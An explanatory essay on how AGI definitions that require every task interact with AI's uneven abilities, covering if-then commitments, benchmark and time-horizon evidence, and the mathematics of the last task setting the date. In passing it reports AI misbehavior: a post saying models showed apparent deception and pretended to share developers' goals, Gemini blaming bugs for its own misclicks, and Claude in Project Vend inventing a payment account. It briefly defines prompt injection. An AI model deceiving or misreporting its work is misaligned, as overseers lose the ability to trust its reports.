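# Uneven AI abilities and AGI definitions that require every task: do they work as triggers for action?

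## AGI definitions, uneven abilities and triggers for action

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI with broadly human-level ability, unlike programs that do one thing, such as play chess or filter spam. The term caught on in the late 1990s and early 2000s among computer scientists who thought their field had become too focused on single tasks, as Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute recalls in Scientific American's 2024 article *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* Definitions of AGI differ in how much ability they require. For a long time these differences hardly mattered, because no machine came close to meeting any of the definitions.

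Forecasters, companies and lawmakers have tied decisions to the term "AGI". Helen Toner, of the Georgetown University research center CSET, wrote in 2026 that the best systems have met some people's definitions of AGI but fall well short of others'. She points to serious claims that AGI had arrived in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026, while other serious people put it a decade or more away. Many definitions of AGI are all-tasks definitions, which a system meets only if it reaches a human standard on every task, or nearly every task, in some list. AI abilities are very uneven, so a system can be far better than people at mathematics and still fail to meet such a definition because it can't fold laundry.

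### What an action trigger is for

An action trigger is a condition that people set in advance, along with what they commit to do once it is met. In AI policy, the most developed version is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky explains in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Under such a commitment, if an AI model has capability X, its developer must have protections Y in place or delay the model.

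In Karnofsky's main example, X is the ability to coach a malicious person through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Y requires the developer to release the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and to store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) where terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. Testers can't check for X by having someone attempt an attack with the model's help, so they use easier tests, such as questions about biology. The commitment can take effect when the results suggest that the model is close to having the ability.

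Karnofsky's best argument for committing in advance is that people can sign the same commitment even if they disagree about timing. Someone who expects the capability next year can sign, and so can someone who expects never to see it, because the sceptic thinks the commitment will require little more than some testing. A company can also plan around the commitment and hire security staff before it needs them.

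The other attraction is that a commitment limits later argument. Once the trigger has occurred, the people who would have to act may have a product to sell and a reason to decide that the trigger was never very important. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, describes a commitment someone might have written in 2020 to pause development if an AI shows what looks like deceptive behavior or pretends to share its developers' goals. According to the post, AI models have since done or nearly done everything on its list. Nobody had committed to a pause, and development continued.

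Katja Grace (2021), of the research group AI Impacts, restates Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known argument that AGI will have no "fire alarm". Yudkowsky says that a fire alarm mainly lets everyone know that everyone else now finds it acceptable to leave the building, and that no AI development will show people in the same way that alarm about AGI is acceptable. A trigger that people have agreed on beforehand might partly serve this purpose.

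Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the think tank RAND, warn against treating indicators as "trip wires". Policy did not change dramatically after AI systems passed professional exams, or after they saturated benchmarks designed to last for years. Thresholds are hard to specify beforehand, people dispute their significance once AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody foresaw. The RAND team prefers triggers that start a reassessment, for instance when AI can complete multiweek software projects on its own.

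The history is weaker evidence than it looks, since nobody had promised to do anything when an AI passed a professional exam. But the worry about specifying thresholds is reasonable, and it is more serious when the threshold is AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) argues that nobody can settle whether a regulatory trigger or a contractual right has taken effect until someone has defined the category it refers to.

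### Four choices inside a definition

Aguilera Briones points out that a phrase like "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" leaves open which humans, which tasks, and under what conditions. For a trigger, four choices matter most: how many of the tasks a system must manage, what kinds of task count, which people set the standard, and whether one system has to do all the required tasks. Below are the first three choices in some well-known wordings, as reported by Toner, Aguilera Briones and the RAND team.

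| Whose definition | Wording | How many | Which tasks | Which humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | "outperform humans at most economically valuable work" | most | paid work | unspecified |
| Google DeepMind | "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks" | most | cognitive | unspecified |
| Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind | "all the cognitive capabilities humans can" | all | cognitive | unspecified |
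| Müller and Bostrom's expert survey (2016) | "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | most | professions | typical human |
| 2023 survey of AI researchers | "every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | all | any | workers |
| "Top human-Expert Dominating AI" | "virtually all cognitive tasks" | nearly all | cognitive | best professionals |

Readers most easily misread AGI definitions on the number of tasks required. OpenAI's charter uses "most", so a system could fail at a large minority of jobs indefinitely and still qualify. The 2023 survey's "every task" allows no failures. Both surveys nonetheless use the same term, high-level machine intelligence, and Sarma and colleagues give it the "every task" meaning in their summary and the "most human professions" meaning two chapters later. Google DeepMind and its chief executive differ in the same way. The word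 "any" is even easier to misread. In "any intellectual task a human can do", it means all of them. A machine that could solve any problem whatever is impossible, because mathematicians have proved that some problems cannot be solved by any computer program.

Definitions of AGI also differ in the kinds of task they include. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted a machine that would "grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke". Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical tasks once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and then whatever a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Toner, in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, a talk from late 2025, calls this a huge difference, and she doubts that cognitive and physical tasks can be cleanly separated. An event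 planner can do most of the job online but will probably do it worse without visiting the venue. A senior chemist can advise a colleague remotely by video call, but the advice rests on decades of tinkering in a laboratory.

The choice of human baseline, the people an AI is compared with, can make an AGI definition much easier or harder to meet even if the task list stays the same. A typical worker is easier to beat than the best professional in each field. Another common baseline is the well-educated adult, which one prominent AGI score uses across ten areas of ability. Including everybody doesn't give a neutral standard either. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) notes that a sample of all ages and health conditions includes babies and people with age-related cognitive decline, so it may set a "human level" that is easier for AI to meet than that of healthy, educated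 adults.

Most definitions barely address whether AGI must be a single system or can be several. OpenAI's charter refers to "systems" and Hassabis to "a system", though the difference in wording may mean nothing. Whether several systems count could still decide if a definition has been met. In his September 2026 article *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, George Musser notes that language models can now call on other computational modules to fill in their weak spots. Engineers can close gaps by adding one specialized module at a time if a language model, a chess engine and a robot controller count together as one system, but not if a single model must do everything.

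Aguilera Briones took the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tested it against six families of definition. One family, based on task performance, supported the claim, and three did not. An economic family gave no answer without data on how far AI was replacing labor, and the last rules out yes-or-no verdicts on principle. Aguilera Briones did all the scoring alone, on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the individual verdicts are not reliable. Their spread still warns anyone drafting a contract that the choice of definition can change whether the same system counts as AGI.

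### Where "jagged" comes from

If AI had improved evenly, from the level of a schoolchild to that of a graduate, a system might have met all these definitions at about the same time, and few people would have cared about the wording. Toner uses this to explain why the disagreement stayed harmless for so long. Instead, AI has developed a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that differs sharply from the human one, which is called jaggedness.

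Moravec's paradox, a 1988 observation about uneven machine abilities, holds that what is easy for people tends to be hard for machines, and vice versa. Computers did complex mathematics long before most robots could turn a doorknob.

The word "jagged" came much later, from an experiment with management consultants. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (working paper September 2023, journal publication March 2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues gave 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants realistic assignments. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, then a leading language model, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute, summarizes the results. On a product-innovation assignment, consultants with GPT-4 finished 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster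 and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. On a brand-strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes, 84.5% of consultants without AI were right, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those who also had the prompt-writing introduction. GPT-4 analyzed the numbers correctly but missed the clues, and many consultants accepted its wrong conclusion.

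Both assignments looked like ordinary consulting work. The researchers used the term "jagged frontier" to mean that tasks that seem about equally hard to a person can lie on opposite sides of the line between what the AI can and can't do. Their results come from a 2023 model and are little guide to current ones, but the concept is still used, and the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy helped popularize it. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) stresses that the failures are often local and opaque. A small change in phrasing or formatting can make a model get something wrong that it had gotten right, and users have trouble predicting when this will happen.

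Human abilities are uneven too. The psychologist Alison Gopnik, who doubts that general intelligence exists in anyone or anything, told Scientific American that young children are fast, flexible learners but poor long-term planners, and that these abilities can work against each other. Adults also differ from one another by schooling, trade and culture. *On Jaggedness* (Coey, 2026) defines jaggedness as strengths and weaknesses "relative to humans". A pocket calculator beats everyone at long division, and if the list of tasks were based on what machines do well, human ability would look uneven. So a claim that an AI is uneven always depends on a human baseline and a chosen list of tasks.

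### No standard list of human tasks

Angshul Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, gives mathematical form to the question of who chooses the list of tasks. Majumdar argues that "human-level" fails as a definition because there is no canonical distribution of human tasks, no agreed way to add abilities together, and no fixed budget of time and resources at which to compare performance. In Majumdar's framework, the claim that an agent A is AGI must be written as AGI(A | T, μ, Π, B), where T is a set of tasks, μ is the weight each task carries, Π is the scoring method and B is the budget. Without μ, neither the claim nor a forecast of the year in which AGI will arrive has a definite truth value.

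One of the theorems bears directly on all-tasks definitions. If a system must reach the pass mark under every possible weighting of the tasks, so that testers can't pick a flattering one, its worst task decides the result (a weakest-link criterion). In symbols, the minimum over all weightings μ of the average score equals the minimum of the score Π over the tasks. Suppose a system scores 0.95, 0.90 and 0.20 on three tasks. It averages about 0.68 with equal weights and 0.86 with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, but the harshest weighting puts everything on the third task and gives 0.20. Adding a fourth task on which the system scores 0.05 lowers its result to 0.05, although the system itself hasn't changed.

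The mathematics is elementary, and Majumdar sometimes claims more than it supports. The proof that AGI status can change with the task distribution compares a distribution containing only a task the agent does well with one containing only a task it does badly. Neither is a realistic picture of human work, so the theorem doesn't show how much results would differ between two realistic distributions.

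Majumdar also writes that "arbitrarily small" shifts in the weights can overturn a verdict, but the proof needs a shift larger than the share of failures that the definition tolerates. If a definition tolerates failure on 10% of tasks by weight and a system fails on 5%, adding a failed task with a weight of 2% raises the failures to about 7%, and the system still passes. With a tolerance of zero, any weight on one failed task makes the system fail. A definition that requires "most" tasks therefore has some protection against disputes about which tasks belong on the list, while one that requires "every" task has none.

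Sarma and colleagues reply to a related objection, that jaggedness makes AGI an incoherent target. They argue that a definition requiring expert performance on all tasks is coherent, and that AI has simply not yet passed the human baseline on all of them. They are right as long as someone has written down which tasks count, but usually nobody has. Even the Google DeepMind researchers who proposed a careful set of AGI levels in 2023 did not specify which tasks to test or how many would make a system general. Their lead author, Meredith Ringel Morris, called the choice of tasks "an active area of research".

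### When a system meets only part of a definition

A system with uneven abilities, judged against a long list of tasks, makes a partial crossing, meaning that it meets some of a definition's conditions but not others. The binding task is the condition that still keeps the definition from being met. Partial crossings are hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system that beats people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on the remaining 20%. Coey notes that some people judge AI by its best performance and others by its worst, so they will disagree about whether the same partial crossing counts as AGI.

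A trigger for action is either met or not met. If it requires an AI system to do every task, then read literally, it isn't met until the system can do the last one, whatever else the system has learned by then. Some of those other abilities may be the reason people wanted a trigger. When a system meets some of the conditions but not others, people have to decide whether to wait for the rest, rewrite the definition or act anyway.

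## What AI does well and badly in late 2026, and why the gaps persist

AI systems in late 2026 meet most AGI definitions only partly and unevenly, and they have gone furthest in mathematics. The research group Epoch AI maintains FrontierMath, a collection of very hard mathematics problems whose hardest part is Tier 4. In September 2026 a new OpenAI model scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4, according to OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, had scored 83.0%. Later models have almost no room to improve, so the test is no longer useful for comparing strong models.

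GPT-6 Astra has also helped produce new mathematics. For more than a decade, the best result on close pairs of prime numbers was that infinitely many pairs lie at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered the figure to 240, and the model then helped lower it to 186. The model also improved a term, unchanged for more than 80 years, in a bound on unusually large gaps between primes.

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Engineers still direct and review the work, so this doesn't mean Claude does 90% of the engineering. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September post, reports that the company has reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher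 a few days. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

### Time horizons

The best-known measure of how much a model can do alone is its time horizon, the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. The evaluation nonprofit METR describes its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task, fits a curve relating the agent's chance of success to the human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder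 set of tasks and that horizons double about every 3.6 months.

A 27-hour horizon means that a model has roughly an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled newcomer 27 hours. People often take it to mean that the model works unattended for 27 hours, but agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers because they don't know the project. An employee who knows the project would often need less time.

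METR's estimate of how quickly AI time horizons double is more reliable than its estimates of the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the spread between human testers would make the horizons 2.3 times longer or shorter. Very long horizons are especially uncertain. In March, Ajeya Cotra of METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was that wide because the older task set contained so few long tasks (Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

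Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) recomputed the time horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are barely harder for AI than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

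### What happens when people ask for reliability

An employee who failed half of their assignments would soon lose the job. METR also publishes horizons for an 80% success rate, which are much shorter. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a running thread on the forum LessWrong, lists the horizons for GPT-5, released in August 2025, as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 5.5. If the same ratio held for the best models of November 2026, their 27-hour horizon at 50% would correspond to about five hours at 80%.

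GPT-5's time horizon would be much shorter if the required success rate were above 80%. METR models success rate as a logistic function of the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, so GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons determine the rest of its curve, which reaches 99% at about half a minute. That figure is an extrapolation, because METR doesn't report a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, all of them very short. Few AGI definitions say how often a system must succeed at a task to count as able to do it, but on this curve, requiring 99% instead of 50% cuts the horizon from two hours to about half a minute.

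Retrying often doesn't help. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. An average success rate near 50% can therefore include tasks that a model never completes, and one such task means the model doesn't meet a definition that requires every task.

### Real work is harder than test work

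METR's original tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs aren't like that, and METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. OpenAI has since published figures on research tasks inside the company, in a November post that is also called *Research acceleration* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the main estimates:

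| Research work at OpenAI | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Tasks that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents completed these shares without human intervention. They also succeeded at 79% of the work of monitoring training runs but only 25% of writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a trained model for its users. That gap of 54 percentage points is much larger than the 11-point drop in success from the shorter band of tasks to the longer one, so the kind of work seems to matter more here than its length.

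Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses internal data from OpenAI and Google to argue against extrapolating METR's trend. Naam calculates that, at 80% success, estimates based on METR's horizons are 33 times longer than those the same kind of model achieves on real work at OpenAI, and 41 times longer than at Google. Naam's other ratios imply real-work horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

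The comparison probably exaggerates the gap. Naam estimates the METR figure from a general benchmark score. In the OpenAI figure, a task counts against the agent whenever somebody steps in, even if the agent would have finished it. Some tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, though Naam answers this objection in a reply to critics. These problems could explain a severalfold gap, but they would have to be very large to explain a 33-fold one.

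AI could also fail to meet the 2023 survey's definition on cost alone, because that definition requires AI to be cheaper than human workers. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some top researchers run up $23,000 a day in computing bills for coding agents.

Judgment is another weak spot. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

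### Weaknesses that have gone, and some that haven't

OpenAI's launch tables for GPT-6 Astra show how unevenly one generation of models can improve on the last.

| Test | Kind of work | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | mathematics | 83.0% | 97.6% |
| ScreenSpot-Pro | finding items on a computer screen | 76.9% | 92.7% |
| OpenScore String Quartets | reading sheet music | 0.19 of 1 | 0.84 of 1 |
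| OSWorld 2.0 | using a computer | 65.7% | 72.6% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | scientific computing | 22.4% | 64.6% |
| AutomationBench | professional workflows | 18.1% | 41.4% |
| GeneBench Pro | genetics | 32.3% | 37.1% |

A low score on AutomationBench or GeneBench Pro doesn't show that the model is worse than people, because the tables give no human result for either test, and professionals might score 95% or 30%. High scores can mislead too. GPT-6 Astra got 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that models had seen those flaws before, so it built a version from flaws of the preceding three months, and GPT-6 Astra got 39% on that. Prior exposure may not explain the whole drop, because the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit.

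Some famous failures are out of date. In 2025 the AI Village project had several models sell merchandise online. Toner recounts that Google's Gemini reported technical bugs as the cause of its troubles, when nearly all of them came from clicking in the wrong place. The ScreenSpot-Pro scores suggest this problem has mostly gone. By mid-2026 models could get through long games such as Pokémon, and GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3.

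It's less clear whether newer models would still fail as Claude did in Project Vend, Anthropic's 2025 experiment in letting Claude run a small office shop. Claude chose stock, set prices and sold things, but it showed little interest in an offer of $100 for drinks that cost $15, sometimes told customers to pay into an account it had made up, and sold metal cubes at a loss because it hadn't checked what they cost. It also told a customer that it would be waiting by the shop in a navy blazer and a red tie. Models have improved too much since then to assume that they would repeat these mistakes. But good scores on tests that last a few hours don't show that a model can run a business for months, because small errors can accumulate over that time.

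OpenAI's results don't include physical work. The launch tables cover about 40 tests, all of which a model can take through a computer. That is reasonable for a definition limited to cognitive tasks, but the 2023 survey's definition covers "every task", and near-perfect marks on all 40 tests wouldn't show whether AI can do household chores, nursing or construction.

### Why the gaps arise

In the October 2025 talk, Toner gave four reasons to expect AI to stay uneven, and the best supported is that some work is much easier to check than other work. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, the attempts are scored, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. A computer can score a program by running tests on it, or a mathematics answer by comparing it with the known one, so developers can do this on an enormous scale. Nobody can do the same for business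 strategy, where results may take years. Toner's everyday example is arranging summer camps for several children, each with friends going to different ones. This isn't intellectually demanding, but it is hard to say exactly what a good answer would be.

Epoch AI found that AI progress has sped up on three measures, which mainly cover programming and mathematics. Labs have deliberately targeted these areas, and computers can check answers in them automatically. Progress on other work may not have sped up as much.

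Another difficulty is context, because a model can use only the information somebody gives it. A programmer can paste a codebase into the model's input as text. Toner contrasts this with the job of a colleague who manages research grants at Georgetown, which involves several awkward web portals and partly outdated guidance documents. The job also requires knowing whom to ask for an exception, and whether that person prefers email or a phone call. A smarter model would still lack this information, and one that learned it would have to start again at another university.

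Toner's third reason is that in some settings, people want the AI to fail. A scientist and a model working on a research problem have no opponent. An agent that reads the open web may encounter a prompt injection, which is text planted to make the agent follow an attacker's instructions instead of its user's. Military users face opponents with far more resources. A model can therefore do a task well in a test but be unsafe to use for the same task in public.

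The last reason is physical work, which Toner's examples show is easier to automate in some parts of a science than in others. In some materials research, a machine can mix a compound, measure its properties and go on to the next, and laboratories have begun to automate the whole cycle. Toner's husband, a chemist, builds a part in a machine shop, finds that it doesn't quite work, and builds another. On Toner's last visit, a takeout container was taped to one of the instruments. Robots that can mix compounds are of little use for that kind of improvisation.

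Toner offered the list tentatively and asked the audience for additions. Some of the four reasons are likely to last longer than others. Labs can invent ways to score vaguer work, and METR's results on evaluation design suggest some progress already. Better security training may help against today's attackers, but attackers adapt to new defenses.

### A mathematical account of uneven training

Shu and Wei (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence as Uneven Optimization Energy Allocation*, offer a formal theory of why training produces uneven abilities. Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each of which reduces a "loss", a number that measures how badly the model is doing at its training objective. Let g be the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest), η the size of the step, and ∇Cᵢ the direction of change that would most improve capability i. A step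 then improves the capability by about

ΔCᵢ ≈ −η⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩.

The angle brackets measure how far the two directions agree. A capability improves quickly if the changes that reduce the loss also happen to improve it. Shu and Wei define its "energy share" as

Eᵢ = |⟨∇Cᵢ, g⟩| / Σⱼ |⟨∇Cⱼ, g⟩|,

and they define jaggedness as the variance of the total gains across capabilities.

The most useful result is that abilities the training loss barely rewards improve slowly. Suppose a large part of the loss rewards short-range performance and a small part, with weight ε, rewards long-range planning. A planning ability that agrees with the large part only to degree δ, and with the small part to degree at most M, improves by no more than about η(δ + εM) per step. If δ and ε are both 0.01 and M is 1, this limit is 0.02η. An ability that agrees with the large part to degree 1 improves about 50 times as fast.

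Training is also finite, so effort that goes to one capability isn't available for the others. But training one capability also improves another when the directions that improve them are similar, and harms it when those directions are opposed, an effect Shu and Wei call coupling. The capability profile should be most uneven when training concentrates on a few abilities that overlap little with the rest.

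Their central theorem, that concentrated energy produces uneven gains, is less impressive. An energy share is defined as a capability's share of the improvement at one step, so the theorem nearly amounts to the claim that uneven steps add up to an uneven total. It is also false as stated. Suppose one capability receives two units of energy early in training, when each unit yields one unit of improvement, and another receives one unit later, when each unit yields two. Both gain two units, so jaggedness is zero. This case satisfies the theorem's assumptions, but with small steps the theorem implies jaggedness of at least about 0.25. The result holds if energy yields improvement at the same rate throughout training.

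The predictions matter more than the theorem because researchers can test them. Shu and Wei expect that larger models trained on the same narrow objective will improve overall but stay uneven, and that adding an explicit objective for a neglected ability will revive it. If they are right, developers can close many gaps by paying for the extra training. The remaining gaps will be in work that nobody has found worth that cost or that nobody knows how to score.

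### Do abilities rise together?

Models that do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, which is the main statistical argument against lasting unevenness. The pattern is regular enough for Epoch AI to combine many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Statisticians use the term "common factor" for whatever such scores share, and some people conclude from it that AI has a general ability that will eventually improve performance on every task.

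In a simple model with one common factor, the score of model m on task i is

sᵢₘ = aᵢ + bᵢGₘ + eᵢₘ,

where Gₘ is the model's general ability, aᵢ the starting level for the task, bᵢ the rate at which the score rises with general ability, and eᵢₘ whatever is left over. Correlations between tasks don't depend on aᵢ at all. If three successive models score 60, 75 and 90 on one task and 2, 4 and 6 on another, the two sets of scores correlate perfectly, and the second task is still almost entirely undone.

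So a common factor gives some reason to expect better models to improve on their worst tasks too, provided that bᵢ is positive for those tasks. It doesn't show how far behind the worst task is, and nobody can use it to predict when that task will catch up without measuring bᵢ. Measuring bᵢ for a task requires a benchmark, and benchmarks mostly cover work that is easy to set and score on a computer. Some of the correlation may also arise simply because newer models have had more computing power and more training of every kind.

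OpenAI's tables show that models with similar composite scores can differ widely on individual tests. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 60.9 and GPT-6 Astra 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of many tests, but Astra's score was more than twice Sol's on AutomationBench and more than four times Sol's on sheet music. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than both on the index, at 65.7, but ten points lower than Astra on AutomationBench. OpenAI chose which tests to publish at its own product launch and may have preferred those on which Astra had improved most, so these gaps could be larger than usual.

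### Could automated research fill the gaps?

A stronger objection is that AI will soon do AI research, and will then fix whatever AI is still bad at. Toner calls this a typical view among people who expect unevenness to disappear, and doesn't claim it's obviously wrong. The evidence for it has grown since the talk. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Cotra (2026) writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if such acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers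 alone over a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three stages: more capable models supply more research labor, which adds to the total research effort, which produces more capable models. The middle stage may be the weak point, because experiments also need computing power, and extra labor can replace it only up to a point. Davidson thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest versions of this worry, since shortages of computing power haven't prevented it, but that such shortages could still appear later.

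Davidson measures capability at each stage with Epoch's index, so even the claim that a loop of this kind would be powerful is about the common factor. Whether the loop would improve AI's performance on its worst tasks depends on why it does them badly. AI researchers might well invent a way to train models on work that is difficult to score, but the grants office at Georgetown would still have to explain its portals. AI researchers could also design better robots, but somebody would have to build them and test them in real kitchens and on real building sites, at the speed of physical work.

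Automated research would therefore probably close some gaps long before others. It could also make AI's abilities more uneven for a while, as those that are easiest to train move even further ahead. Toner's position allows for this. AI may eventually do everything better than people, but the order in which it gains abilities would still matter a great deal to anyone who has to act before then.

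## Why the last task sets the date

Suppose that a definition lists n tasks, and that AI first reaches the required standard on task i at time Tᵢ. AI meets an all-tasks definition only when it has reached the standard on every task, so the date is

T = max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ).

A definition that requires every task is met only when AI can do the last one, which is usually well after it can do a typical one. A forecaster could therefore be right about every task and still expect the definition to be met years too early. If the tasks are independent, so that early success on one is no evidence about the others, the chance that AI has met the definition by a given year is the product of the chances for each task. For ten tasks that each have a 50% chance of being achieved by 2028, the chance that all ten are achieved by then is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in a thousand.

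A stage that has to wait for several tasks is less likely to start on time than any one of them is to finish on time. Project planners call this merge bias. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, describes two tests that each have a 60% chance of finishing on time and must both be done before the next stage can begin. The chance that both finish on time is 36%, and a third such test lowers it to 22%. In one Coast Guard shipbuilding schedule, 57 strands of work led into a single delivery milestone.

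### A worked example

Let each Tᵢ follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2028 and a standard deviation of 3 years. These figures keep the arithmetic simple and are not a forecast. If the tasks are independent, the expected date is

E[T] = 2028 + 3eₙ,

where eₙ is the expected value of the largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution. There is no exact general formula for eₙ, as the writer Gwern notes, but a computer can work it out: about 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.54 for 10 and 2.51 for 100. So although each task has an expected date of 2028, the expected date for all ten is about 2032.6.

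Going from 10 tasks to 100 adds 2.9 years to the expected wait, but going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 2.2 more. The number of failures a definition allows can matter as much as the number of tasks. With ten independent tasks, AI can do six by about 2028.4 on average, nine by 2031.0 and all ten by 2032.6. A definition that requires "most" of the ten is therefore met about four years before one that requires all of them, and the last task alone accounts for 1.6 of those years.

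The example understates the problem with all-tasks definitions, because it gives every task the same expected date. If nine tasks have an expected date of 2028 and the tenth, perhaps some kind of physical work, has an expected date of 2040, the expected date for the whole list is almost exactly 2040. Using a normal distribution also implies that AI will eventually manage every task. If each of ten tasks had an independent 5% chance of never being managed by AI, there would be a 40% chance that AI never met the definition.

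### What correlation between tasks means

Real tasks aren't independent. More computing power or a better training method helps with many of them at once, and a ban on large training runs would delay nearly all of them. Automated AI research would be another shared cause. Suppose that the dates for any two tasks have correlation ρ. Aksomaitis and Burauskaitė-Harju (2009), in *The Moments of the Maximum of Normally Distributed Dependent Values*, split each variable into a part that all of them share and a part of its own. Measured in standard deviations from the mean, the date for task i is

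Xᵢ = Y + √(1−ρ) Uᵢ,

where Y is the same for every task and averages zero, and the Uᵢ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Because Y moves all the dates together, it has no effect on how far the last task trails the typical one. The largest Xᵢ is Y plus √(1−ρ) times the largest Uᵢ, so the expected extra wait is √(1−ρ) times what it would be for independent tasks. The link between the two cases is old: Owen and Steck (1962), in *Moments of Order Statistics from the Equicorrelated Multivariate Normal Distribution*, had already shown how to get results for the correlated case from the independent one.

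| Number of tasks | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028.0 | 2028.0 | 2028.0 |
| 4 | 2031.1 | 2030.2 | 2029.0 |
| 10 | 2032.6 | 2031.3 | 2029.5 |
| 100 | 2035.5 | 2033.3 | 2030.4 |

The correlation is how far a surprise about one task should move the forecast for another. Suppose AI can manage a software project three years earlier than expected. With a correlation of 0.5, a forecaster should bring the date for nursing forward by a year and a half. The date shouldn't move if the correlation is zero, and should move by the full three years if it is 1. This is different from a correlation between benchmark scores, which can be high just because newer models do better on both benchmarks.

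Nobody knows the right value of ρ for AI. It is probably high for two kinds of programming and much lower for programming and plumbing.

The model is symmetric around 2028, so AI masters the first of ten independent tasks about as long before that year as it masters the last one after it. The partial crossing, the time between the two, lasts about nine years on average, or six and a half with a correlation of 0.5. Coey notes that judging by the worst case counts as caution in some branches of decision theory, but calls it "a lagging indicator, closer to the opposite of caution" when abilities are this uneven.

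### Harms that need only part of the list

People usually want a trigger to come before some harm. Suppose that the harm needs only some of the tasks, a subset S of the full list D, and needs each at a level no higher than the definition's bar. Let Hᵢ be the time at which AI reaches the level that the harm needs on task i. Any system that has reached the bar has also reached every lower level, so Hᵢ ≤ Tᵢ. If AI keeps the abilities it gains, the harm becomes possible at the latest Hᵢ in S, and

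max(Hᵢ over S) ≤ max(Tᵢ over S) ≤ max(Tᵢ over D).

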